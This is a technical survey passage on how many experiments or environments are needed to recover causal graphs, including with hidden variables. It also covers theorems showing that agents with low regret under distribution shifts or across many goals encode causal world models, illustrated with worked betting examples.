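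Passive observation reveals a little more with three variables. In the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z, and in the fork X ← Y → Z, X and Z are independent once we know Y. In the collider X → Y ← Z, they are independent at first but become dependent once we know Y. Observation can therefore identify the collider but cannot distinguish the other three graphs from one another. Two graphs imply the same independencies, and so are equivalent, if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unlinked causes. The 25 possible graphs over three variables fall into 11 such classes.

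Some classes are very large. If every pair of variables is linked, the graph implies no independencies, so any causal order fits the data, and sixteen variables have about 2 × 10^13 possible orders.

### Designed experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments reduce such a class to a single graph. Randomizing a variable cuts the arrows into it, so what an experiment reveals about two variables depends on which of them it randomizes:

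- If it randomizes just one, it shows whether an arrow runs from that variable to the other.
- If it randomizes neither, it shows whether an arrow joins them, but not necessarily which way it points.
- If it randomizes both, it shows nothing about the pair.

In the worst case, every pair of variables needs two experiments. Either each experiment randomizes a different member of the pair and not the other, or one experiment randomizes just one member and the second randomizes neither.

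If each experiment randomizes one variable, recovering the whole graph for p variables takes p − 1 experiments in the worst case when p is more than two, or 15 for 16 variables. These experiments randomize every variable except one. Any pair of randomized variables is tested in both directions. A pair that includes the remaining variable is tested once when we randomize its partner, and again when we randomize a third variable and leave both alone. With 16 variables, fourteen experiments would leave two variables that are never randomized. If every pair is linked and those two are next to each other in the causal order, reversing the arrow between them changes none of the independencies in any experiment. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the number needed in the worst case.

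Randomizing many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. Number the 16 variables from 0 to 15 in binary, using four digits. Run one experiment for each digit, randomizing every variable that has a 1 in that position. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes only one of the two variables. A fifth experiment, with no interventions, shows which pairs are linked. In general, the number of experiments for p variables is log2(p), rounded down, plus 1.

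Three experiments are not enough for 16 variables. Each variable is either randomized or not in each experiment, which allows only 2³ = 8 patterns, so some variables would share a pattern and no experiment would test the direction of an arrow between them. Four experiments allow 16 patterns, but using all 16 means randomizing one variable every time, which hides all the arrows into it. With 15 variables, we could drop that pattern, and four experiments would be enough.

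Real experiments can often change only a few variables at a time. Eberhardt and colleagues give a formula for this case, but it overestimates the minimum number of experiments. For 16 variables, it gives 11 experiments if each can randomize at most two variables, and seven if each can randomize at most four. A construction in Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, needs only ten and six. The six-experiment design never randomizes one variable, randomizes six variables once and nine twice, and gives each of the 16 variables a different pattern of interventions.

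These counts assume that there are no feedback loops, no hidden common causes and no selection bias, that the independencies in the data match the graph exactly, and that data are unlimited. Easy graphs need fewer experiments. For the chain Z → Y → X, randomizing Z is enough, because it shows that Z affects Y and that Z and X are independent given Y. Y is therefore not a collider, so the remaining arrow must run from Y to X.

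If two variables may share a hidden cause, leaving both alone no longer shows whether an arrow joins them. Hyttinen and colleagues report that in linear models every pair then needs a test from each side. One variable at a time, this takes all 16 experiments. With many at once, we need the smallest number of experiments m for which

C(m, m/2) ≥ p, rounding m/2 down

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k experiments from m. Five experiments give ten combinations and six give 20, so 16 variables need six. Each variable gets its own combination of three experiments. No combination contains another, so for any two variables, some experiment randomizes the first without the second and some other experiment does the reverse. This result even allows feedback loops. Without assuming linearity, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that p single-variable experiments or 2·log2(p) larger ones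 are enough, which is 16 or eight.

### Letting the fewest mechanisms change

When the environments are countries or years, nobody has randomized the variables. The changes between environments are often soft, meaning that they alter a variable's noise or how it depends on its parents, without cutting the arrows into it. The learner usually doesn't know which variables changed and has to infer that along with the graph. The environments also aren't guaranteed to provide the tests needed for every pair of variables.

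Suppose again that Y = X + noise, with three environments.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of the noise in Y | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Best coefficient for predicting X from Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Between A and B, only the distribution of X changes. Explaining the same data with Y causing X would require two changes, one in the distribution of Y and one in how X depends on Y. Perry and colleagues prove that this holds generally for two variables, provided changes do not happen to cancel. If just one mechanism changes, the true direction requires one change and the wrong direction requires two. If both mechanisms change, both directions require two, so comparing them does not show which is true.

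This argument relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that differences between environments usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues define a Mechanism Shift Score. A proposed graph's score is the number of variables whose distribution given their parents in that graph differs between two environments, summed over all pairs of environments. No graph can score lower than the true one, because a mechanism that really changed also looks changed under every other graph, but another graph can tie with it. In the table, X → Y scores 4 and Y → X scores 6.

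The score compares two environments at a time, which matters because both mechanisms change somewhere across A, B and C. A method that pools all three therefore finds two changed mechanisms whichever way the arrow points. In Perry and colleagues' simulations with six variables and perfect tests, the pairwise score eventually identified the whole graph as environments were added, while a pooled method ended up identifying only the equivalence class.

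They also derive a guarantee. If every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between any two environments, the score singles out the true graph with probability at least

1 − M · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(m/2), rounding m/2 down

where M is the number of graphs in the equivalence class. The table shows how many environments make this at least 95% when every pair of variables is linked.

| Variables | Graphs in the class | Environments, ρ = 0.5 | Environments, ρ = 0.1 or 0.9 |
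|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 26 | 80 |
| 6 | 720 | 68 | 204 |
| 16 | 2 × 10^13 | 236 | 714 |

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. It is lowest when each mechanism changes about half the time, since rare changes reveal little and near-universal ones are hard to attribute. The bound is conservative because its proof uses only m/2 separate pairs of environments, while the score uses every pair.

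Perry and colleagues tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins in nine experimental conditions. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the network that biologists generally accept. The exceptions involved proteins whose relations are disputed or may form feedback loops. This test was easier than recovering a whole graph, because the equivalence class of the accepted network was given and only the directions of arrows had to be found. The method also requires any hidden common cause to stay fixed within each environment, and Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify.

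### When every variable changes at once

Environments in which every mechanism changes can still be informative if only the noise changes and the equations stay fixed. Suppose Y equals X plus independent noise, and the variance of X rises from 1 to 4 while that of the noise rises from 1 to 9. Both mechanisms change whether we assume X → Y or Y → X, so counting changed mechanisms can't determine the direction. But the best coefficient for predicting Y from X is 1 in both environments, while the coefficient for predicting X from Y falls from 0.5 to 0.31, so only X → Y is compatible with fixed equations.

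The three-environment theorem in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* extends this idea to nonlinear models with any number of variables. It requires a base environment and two others in which the noise of every variable has shifted. There must be no feedback loops or hidden common causes, and the noise values must be recoverable from the observed variables.

For two variables, the proof uses the slope of the log probability density. Subtracting one environment's slope from the base environment's removes a term shared by all environments. Dividing the difference for one environment by the difference for the other then removes a factor from the effect's equation. The resulting ratio for the effect depends only on the effect's own noise, so it is independent of the cause, while the ratio for the cause depends on both noise terms, so it is not independent of the effect. Checking these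 independencies shows which variable is the cause.

Three environments are fewer than the five designed experiments needed for 16 variables, but the results do not conflict. Eberhardt and colleagues' lower bound applies to learners that use only independencies within each experiment, whereas this theorem relies on comparing whole distributions while the equations stay fixed. It is not yet known how much of the graph can be identified when only some of the noise terms shift.

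### Hidden variables in a linear mixture

When the variables in the graph are hidden, the learner has to recover them as well as the arrows. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) study n hidden variables that affect one another linearly and are observed only through a linear mixture. They prove that n + 1 environments are enough: one without interventions, and one for each hidden variable with a perfect intervention on that variable alone. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's parents but lets its value vary randomly. The learner doesn't need to know which variable is intervened on in each environment.

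In the worst case, leaving out even one of these interventions makes recovery impossible. Squires and colleagues give an example with two hidden variables:

- Z2 = e2
- Z1 = −Z2 + e1
- X1 = −2Z1 + 2Z2
- X2 = 2Z1 − Z2

Here e1 and e2 are independent noise terms of variance 1, and the learner sees only X1 and X2. Substituting gives X1 = −2e1 + 4e2 and X2 = 2e1 − 3e2. A model with no arrow between the hidden variables, where Z1 = e1, Z2 = e2 and the mixture has these new coefficients, produces the same data. The two models still produce the same data if the variance of e2 is reduced to 1/4. A perfect intervention on Z1 would distinguish them. If it cut the arrow from Z2 and left the noise in Z1 unchanged, the variance of X1 would fall from 20 to 8. In the model without an arrow, no intervention on Z1 could bring it below 16.

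"Recovered" here means that the learner gets the right graph up to relabeling and rescaling of the hidden variables. It cannot determine which variable we call Z1 or what units we measure it in. If the interventions are soft, n of them guarantee recovery of only the ancestor relations, which show whether one variable affects another but not whether it does so directly.

The method can need a lot of data. Squires and colleagues fitted a model to gene activity in about 90,000 lung cancer cells, then tested whether their method could recover that model from simulated data, with sample sizes from 1 million to 100 million. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the theory to cases with more hidden variables than measured ones, and shows that covariances are then no longer enough and the learner needs non-Gaussian noise.

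One intervention per variable is necessary only if each environment acts on a single variable. Lee and colleagues' logarithmic result uses the same condition on pairs as Hyttinen and colleagues' designs for hidden common causes, so six environments with interventions can be enough for 16 hidden variables. Lee and colleagues note that no method could improve on logarithmic growth in general, because the number of designed experiments needed grows logarithmically even when every variable is visible and the targets are known.

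Soft changes to many variables at once can also help. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) proves that n sufficiently varied environments are enough for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. If each environment makes a soft change to just one variable, the number needed in the worst case grows with n². A variable with many parents has a separate coefficient for each, and the learner has to see those coefficients vary in every possible direction. An environment that changes all the equations provides new coefficients for every variable at once.

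With soft changes, Jin and Syrgkanis recover the graph exactly, but a recovered variable may be mixed with any parent that also directly affects all of that variable's children. Suppose an illness raises body temperature, and temperature affects nothing else in the model. The learner then cannot distinguish temperature from temperature plus a multiple of the illness's severity. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is generally unavoidable without interventions that cut arrows.

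### Hidden variables in a general mixture

If the mixture can be any smooth invertible function, the known guarantees need more interventions or stronger assumptions. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, place no restriction on the form of the causal equations either. For two hidden variables, they prove that an environment without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, barring exact coincidences. For n hidden variables, they use two different perfect interventions on each, for a total of 2n environments. The learner must know which environments form a pair, but not which variable each pair targets. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, remove the need to know the pairs.

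Recovery is again up to relabeling and rescaling, but the rescaling can now be nonlinear, so a learner might recover the cube of a temperature instead of the temperature itself. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot remove this ambiguity. The learner therefore cannot predict the exact value an intervention will produce, although a measure of how strongly one variable influences another stays the same under any such rescaling.

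They do not prove that two interventions per variable are necessary. In a small experiment with three hidden variables and a known causal order, one intervention on each was enough for approximate recovery. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that one is also enough if the hidden variables affect one another linearly with Gaussian noise. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) proves, without restricting the form of the equations, that at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable identifies the graph in some models where each measured variable reflects particular hidden ones.

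Without perfect interventions, the count can rise sharply. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* allows unknown soft changes to several variables at once, and assumes that each hidden variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. To recover every arrow, its method needs at least

3n + 3k + t − 2s + 1

environments. Here k is the number of linked pairs, counting two causes of the same variable as linked, t is the number of triangles among those links, and s is the number of variables that affect no other. A chain of 16 variables would require 92 environments, and a graph with every pair linked would require 967.

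| Result | Mixture | Interventions | Environments for 16 hidden variables | Hidden variables recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Hold several variables constant | 6, plus data without interventions at two noise levels | Order and scale |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Soft, on many variables | 16 | Order, scale and mixing with some parents |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | One perfect per variable | 17 | Order and scale |
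| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | Two perfect per variable | 32 | Order and nonlinear rescaling |
| *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | General | Soft, on any variables | 92 to 967, for the two graphs above | Order, nonlinear rescaling and mixing with some parents |

All five guarantees in the table recover the full graph up to relabeling. Those that need fewer environments are not necessarily easier to satisfy. Jin and Syrgkanis object that it is unclear how anyone could intervene on exactly one hidden variable before knowing what the hidden variables are. Environments that arise on their own are more likely to involve soft changes to several variables. For such changes, only one guarantee in the table allows a general mixture, and it needs the most environments of the five.

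## How many shifts must an agent handle before it must have a causal model?

If an agent chooses optimally under a certain infinite family of shifts, its choices determine the causal model of its task exactly. With a finite number of shifts, even an optimal agent's choices narrow the model's probabilities only to a range, though two well-chosen shifts can be enough to reveal a causal arrow. These are numbers of shifts an agent can handle, not numbers of environments it needs in training.

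The previous sections covered what data a learner needs to recover a causal model. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start instead with an agent that already performs well, however it was trained, and ask what it must have learned. The idea that good control requires a model is older. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem that people often summarize as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as a model in the theorem's sense. Richens and Everitt avoid this by requiring the agent to adapt when the world changes.

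### Bets and shifts

A decision task in their sense has a decision, a utility and chance variables that describe the world. The utility depends on the decision and some of the chance variables. The agent may see some of the chance variables or none, and its policy gives the probability of each decision for each observation it might make. Regret is again how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible policy, here in average utility.

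For example, suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Y equals 1 with probability 0.7. Betting on 1 earns 0.7 on average and betting on 0 earns 0.3, so a bet on 0 has a regret of 0.4.

A shift is an intervention on the chance variables. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap 0 and 1. They exclude rules such as "set Y equal to X" because such a rule makes sense only if Y does not cause X, which we can't assume before we know the graph. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. For example, a mixture might set Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. Since q can be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many shifts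 of this kind.

### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt prove the following:

1. If an agent's policies are optimal under every mixture of local interventions, they determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, including variables that affect it only through the agent's decision.
2. If the policies have regret of at most δ under every such mixture, they determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Its graph contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones.
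3. Conversely, a causal model is enough to find an optimal policy under any of these shifts, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

The first two theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any chance variable that affects the utility. Betting on the weather satisfies this, but steering a car does not.
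- The best policy depends on how the chance variables are distributed. If one decision were best in all circumstances, the agent could ignore every shift.
- The probabilities and utilities avoid certain exact coincidences, which have zero probability, as in earlier theorems. For example, if X changes only the variance of Y, and the expected utility depends only on Y's average, no policy reveals anything about X.
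- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed.

Anyone recovering the causal model from the agent's policies must also know the utility function and the list of chance variables, which must include all common causes. The agent does not need to observe those variables.

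### Reading a probability from a change of bet

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a shift sets Y to 0 with probability q. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.7(1 − q), and the best bet is 1 as long as

0.7(1 − q) > 0.5

The two sides are equal at q = 1 − 0.5/0.7 = 0.286. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 can find it by raising q until the agent switches its bet to 0, then calculating 0.5/(1 − 0.286) = 0.7.

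If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switching point is less informative. The two bets are worth almost the same near q = 0.286, and choosing the worse one gives a regret of at most 0.05 for any q between 0.25 and 0.321, so the agent could switch anywhere in that interval. The observer's estimate would be between 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 and 0.5/0.679 = 0.74. With regret of up to 0.01, it would be between 0.693 and 0.707. The possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to the regret, as the second theorem requires.

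An agent can meet a loose enough bound on regret without knowing anything about Y. In this task, for example, an agent that bets by tossing a coin never has a regret above 0.5.

### Which way does the arrow point?

A second variable, X, equals 1 in 50% of cases. Y equals 1 in 80% of cases where X = 1 and 60% of cases where X = 0, or 70% overall. A model in which X causes Y and a model in which Y causes X fit these figures equally well. In the second model, X equals 1 in 57% of cases where Y = 1 and 33% of cases where Y = 0.

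We can tell the two apart by fixing X and repeating the procedure, with X hidden from the agent. If X causes Y, fixing X at 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 to 0.8, and the agent switches at q = 0.375. If Y causes X, fixing X does not change Y's distribution, and the agent still switches at q = 0.286.

In the second model, these bets show only that X doesn't affect Y. To find the arrow from Y to X, we let the agent see X and use a different mixture. With probability q, it sets both X and Y to 1. Otherwise it sets Y to 0 and leaves X alone. When the agent sees X = 1, it should bet that Y = 1 if

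q > (1 − q) · (the probability that X = 1 when Y is set to 0)

If Y causes X, that last probability is 1/3 and the agent switches at q = 0.25. If X causes Y, setting Y has no effect on X, so the probability is 1/2 and the agent switches at q = 0.333. We can do the same with Y set to 1, using a mixture that sets Y to 0 and X to 1 with probability q.

| Fixed variable | What the agent sees | Switching point if X → Y | Switching point if Y → X |
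|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | nothing | 0.375 | 0.286 |
| X = 0 | nothing | 0.167 | 0.286 |
| Y = 0 | X = 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Y = 1 | X = 1 | 0.333 | 0.364 |

In each model, the switching point changes only when we change the value of the cause.

The bets also reveal probabilities for variables that the agent never bets on. If X causes Y, the first two rows give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for Y, and the original example gave 0.7 without fixing X. Weighted by how often X takes each value, 0.8 and 0.6 average to 0.7 only if X equals 1 half of the time. The general proof similarly starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and uses their probabilities to work out those of their parents, then those of the parents' parents.

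With a regret of up to 0.05, the estimates in the first two rows would range from 0.76 to 0.84 and from 0.57 to 0.63, far enough apart to show that X affects Y. If the true probabilities were 0.71 and 0.69, the ranges would overlap, and Richens and Everitt's method would leave out the arrow from X to Y. The method can therefore miss weak causes, but it never adds false ones.

Richens and Everitt count hiding X from the agent as a local intervention, but *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an Alignment Forum post, disputes this. Setting an input to a constant would hide its value from the agent, but would also change the input's effects on everything else. The theorems therefore seem to require an agent that handles missing inputs as well as shifts.

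### How many shifts is that?

The theorems assume competence under a continuum of shifts, and exact recovery needs infinitely many. An agent that sees nothing, never randomizes and has two possible bets can respond to 20 shifts in at most 2^20 ways, about a million. But the probability that Y = 1 can take infinitely many values, so some values must produce the same 20 bets.

Approximate recovery takes few questions. An observer can start at q = 0.5, where the agent bets on 0, so the switching point is lower. At q = 0.25 the agent bets on 1, so the switching point is higher. Each further question halves the interval, and ten questions reduce it to 1/1,024. In this example, an error in the switching point causes an error of almost the same size in the probability. (Richens and Everitt's own algorithm draws q at random many times and records how often each bet comes up. A standard error of 0.001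 would take about 200,000 draws.)

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, asking more questions does not help much. The search ends somewhere between 0.25 and 0.321, no matter how long it runs.

The observer asks the ten questions after the agent has been trained, so they are not training environments. The agent must be able to handle 1,023 possible values of q rather than just ten, because the observer chooses each question based on the previous answer. But a single training environment might prepare it for all of them. An agent that has learned from ordinary data that Y equals 1 in 70% of cases can calculate the best bet for every q, including values it has never encountered.

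The number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables. If we don't know the graph, we may need a separate probability for each variable under every combination of values of the others. Two yes-or-no variables have four such probabilities, as in the table, and ten have 5,120. At ten questions per probability, ten variables require over 50,000 questions. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how many sampled queries are enough to recover the model.

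### Competence under fewer shifts

Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to still reveal some causal knowledge, but leave the details to future work. The betting example shows some of what to expect.

Suppose the agent bets optimally when q is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and we know nothing about its other bets. It bets on 1 at q = 0.2 and on 0 at q = 0.3, so the probability that Y = 1 is between 0.625 and 0.714. If the agent bets optimally only at q = 0 and q = 1, we can infer only that this probability is at least 0.5. We learn nothing about X in either case, because none of the shifts involves it.

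An arrow can be easier to detect than a probability. Suppose two shifts both set Y to 0 with probability 0.25, one with X fixed at 1 and the other with X fixed at 0. If X causes Y as above, Y equals 1 with probability 0.6 under the first shift and 0.45 under the second, so an optimal agent changes its bet. It would have no reason to change if X had no effect on Y. Two shifts can therefore reveal the arrow, but only if they set Y to 0 with a suitable probability. If that probability is 0.1 instead, Y equals 1 with probabilities 0.72 and 0.54, and the agent bets on 1 both times. The range of suitable probabilities is narrower when the effect is weaker. If, without the chance of being set to 0, Y equaled 1 with probability 0.71 when X is 1 and 0.69 when X is 0, the two shifts would reveal the arrow only if they set Y to 0 with a probability between 0.275 and 0.296.

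An agent's behavior under some shifts may not determine its behavior under others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on its behavior in environments where nobody has observed it. The paper describes these bounds as a theoretical limit on what we can infer from behavior alone. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), competence at a limited set of goals also leaves parts of a world model undetermined.

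### What the theorems imply about training

Suppose a learning algorithm could guarantee low regret under all these shifts. We could run it, query the resulting agent as above, and obtain an approximate causal model. Because the algorithm can use only its training data and built-in assumptions, these must together contain enough information to identify the model to that accuracy. Without that information, no learning algorithm can offer the guarantee.

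In the two-variable example, a learner with unlimited data from the original environment, and none from any shift, can determine exactly how often each combination of X and Y occurs, but not which variable causes the other. Suppose a shift fixes X at 0 and sets Y to 0 with probability 0.23. If X causes Y, then Y equals 1 with probability 0.46, and the best prediction is 0. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.54, and the best prediction is 1. Either prediction has a regret of about 0.08 under one of the two models. Choosing by coin toss limits the regret to 0.04 under both, and no such learner can guarantee less.

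The loss is larger when the variables are more closely related. Suppose X and Y always agree, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. If a shift fixes X at 1 and sets Y to 0 with probability 1/3, Y equals 1 with probability 0.67 under one model and 0.33 under the other. Even guessing Y by a coin toss then has a regret of 0.17 under either model.

Limits on causal discovery therefore also limit what training can achieve. In the previous section's example with 16 variables, 14 single-variable experiments could leave the direction of one arrow undetermined. If both variables joined by that arrow affect the utility, training on those 14 environments generally can't guarantee a learner arbitrarily low regret under every shift, however much data it has from each.

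Richens and Everitt consider a learner that predicts a label Y from features X, where Y causes X. Without further assumptions, labelled data from one environment do not determine the causal direction. Adding unlabelled features from a shifted environment can remove this ambiguity, because a change in Y also changes the distribution of X. In the betting example, setting Y to 0 reduces the share of cases with X = 1 from 50% to 33% if Y causes X, and leaves it at 50% if X causes Y.

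A learner might still happen to choose the right model, but the training data would not rule out the others. The theorems also don't give a number of training environments. The number needed to identify the causal structure depends on the assumptions we make, and for some models it is one.

### A simulation with two hidden variables

Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 decision tasks. Each had two yes-or-no chance variables, X and Y, that the agent could not see. The direction of the arrow between them, their probabilities and the utility function were chosen at random. The procedure could apply shifts to X and Y, but its only data were the agent's decisions.

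The agents were also simulated. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision for each shift and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret bound. They measured the bound relative to the difference in average utility between the two decisions before any shift. When the bound was 30% of that difference, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The error appeared to grow more slowly than the regret bound.

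This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract causal knowledge from an imperfect agent. But the agents' choices came from a program that was given the true model, so the simulation does not test whether training produces such agents. The procedure also had only two possible graphs to choose from and was given the exact utility function.

### When decisions change the world

Robots and drivers affect the variables that determine how well they do, so the theorems above do not cover them. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar result for such cases in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They call a task mediated if the decision affects the utility through some other part of the world.

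The workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* illustrates the method with a task in which an agent's decision affects B, B may affect A, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. If a shift fixes B, the decision can no longer influence A, and the task becomes a simple bet on A. The agent's switching point then shows that A equals 0 with probability 0.7 when B is fixed at 0, and with probability 0.1 when B is fixed at 1. Because these probabilities differ, B must be a parent of A.

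The extension requires more knowledge in advance. We have to know which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects them, and how they respond. In another of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, an agent controls a garden sprinkler and wants the grass to be wet without wasting water. We would need to know how the sprinkler and the rain determine whether the grass is wet. We could then infer from the agent's policies how likely rain is in each month. The workshop paper's method also requires perfectly optimal policies, and the complexity of its algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables.

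The method also applies to agents that act repeatedly while seeing only part of the world. Two consecutive time steps are enough to recover the causal model if the rules of the world stay the same over time, but they can mislead if the rules change. Ceriscioli and Mohan imagine a farm where irrigation raises soil moisture in the dry season but makes no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. Data from two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation does not affect soil moisture.

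### Does the agent have to know which shift occurred?

The Alignment Forum post objects that the agent learns about each shift from outside the causal graph, whereas real agents have to detect changes with sensors that are part of the world. In the original betting task, the agent observes nothing, so if it weren't told about the shift, it would have to use the same policy for every q. The safest such policy bets on 1 about 29% of the time, and its regret is still about 0.29 when q is 0 or 1.

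Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that does well without knowing the shift could be told it and ignore it, so the theorems apply to that agent too. This is correct, but it means fewer real agents meet the theorems' requirements.

Identifying which shift has occurred can also be impossible. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. The shift could be turning half of the tails into heads, or it could be turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both produce the same results, so the agent can't tell which occurred. They propose that an agent keep a probability for each possible shift and update it after every observation, and they prove that standard planning methods still work. However, their planner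 has a causal model from the start, so their work does not show how an agent would acquire one.

### Is the model inside the agent?

*General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with", so using that assumption to show that the agent has one risks circular reasoning. Together, Richens and Everitt's theorems do make low regret under these shifts equivalent to having the information in a causal model. This limits how we can use the theorems, though it is not a flaw in the proofs, since the equivalence is far from obvious. To conclude that a particular agent has a causal model, we would have to show that it does well under an enormous range of interventions, which no practical test could check one by one. The 2025 paper instead starts from an agent's competence at achieving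 goals.

An agent might "have" a causal model only in the sense that an observer can reconstruct one from its behavior. The Alignment Forum post argues that the theorems show no more than this, and so calls the term "world model" misleading here. It compares them to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics, by which an observer can derive a utility function from any set of choices that satisfies certain axioms. That theorem does not imply that the person who made the choices has such a function stored in their head. Levine similarly notes that the theorem about causal models leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) avoids the issue by calculating only how much information about the world an optimal policy contains.

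The betting agent could pass every test in which X is hidden by storing three switching points: 0.375 when X is fixed at 1, 0.167 when X is fixed at 0, and 0.286 otherwise. We could calculate the probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 from this list, so it contains the same information as a causal model. But the agent would not have to represent X as a cause of Y, or reason about causes at all. If we gave it a new utility function, it might not find the best policy, even though someone who extracted the causal model from its bets could.

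Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and the example supports this. Their broader claim that there is no robust control without "understanding" depends on counting this information as understanding. The distinction doesn't affect what training data a learner needs, because the learner can't find the right switching points for X unless its data or its assumptions determine whether X causes Y.

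## Does success on a finite set of tests force a causal model?

Training never covers the infinite family of shifts in Richens and Everitt's theorems. At best, it produces an agent with low average regret on a finite number of situations. Low average regret can be enough to guarantee that the agent's choices encode a fairly accurate model of what its actions do. But it allows large errors in a few places, and tests don't constrain distinctions they don't probe. An agent can even master every goal in one environment without its behavior determining which variables cause which.

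### Replacing shifts with goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and some let the agent choose between sequences, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. Regret, δ, is relative here, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

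The proof again relies on the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button turns a machine on. We give the agent the goal of pressing the button ten times, resetting the machine after each press. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes: the machine turns on at most k times, or more than k times. It succeeds if that outcome occurs. If the button works 70% of the time, "more than six" is right in 65% of cases and "more than seven" in only 38%. An optimal agent therefore switches to "at most" when k reaches 7. From that switch, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

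With a regret of up to 0.5, the agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8. If the goal involved 100 presses, it could switch anywhere from 68 to 72, which is a much narrower range in proportion. In general, if the true probability is P and the goal involves n attempts, the error in our estimate is at most

√( P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)) )

Longer goals can therefore compensate for poor performance. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 reveals a probability of 0.7 to within 0.015 when n is 10,000.

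The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain length, but the proof needs only about n goals for each combination of state, action and next state, where n is the number of attempts in each goal. The total is roughly n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 such combinations, so goals with 100 attempts would require about 200,000 tests. Finding each switching point by repeated halving would take only seven tests per combination, or 14,000 in all.

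*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplifies the goals further. It is enough to offer the agent a choice between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row. The paper also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the agent could toss a coin, as in the betting task.

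### Short-sighted agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that if success depends only on the next state, even an optimal agent's choices put no limits on any of the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the states it wants. If one button works 90% of the time and another 10%, it should press the first, and it should do the same if the rates are 51% and 49%.

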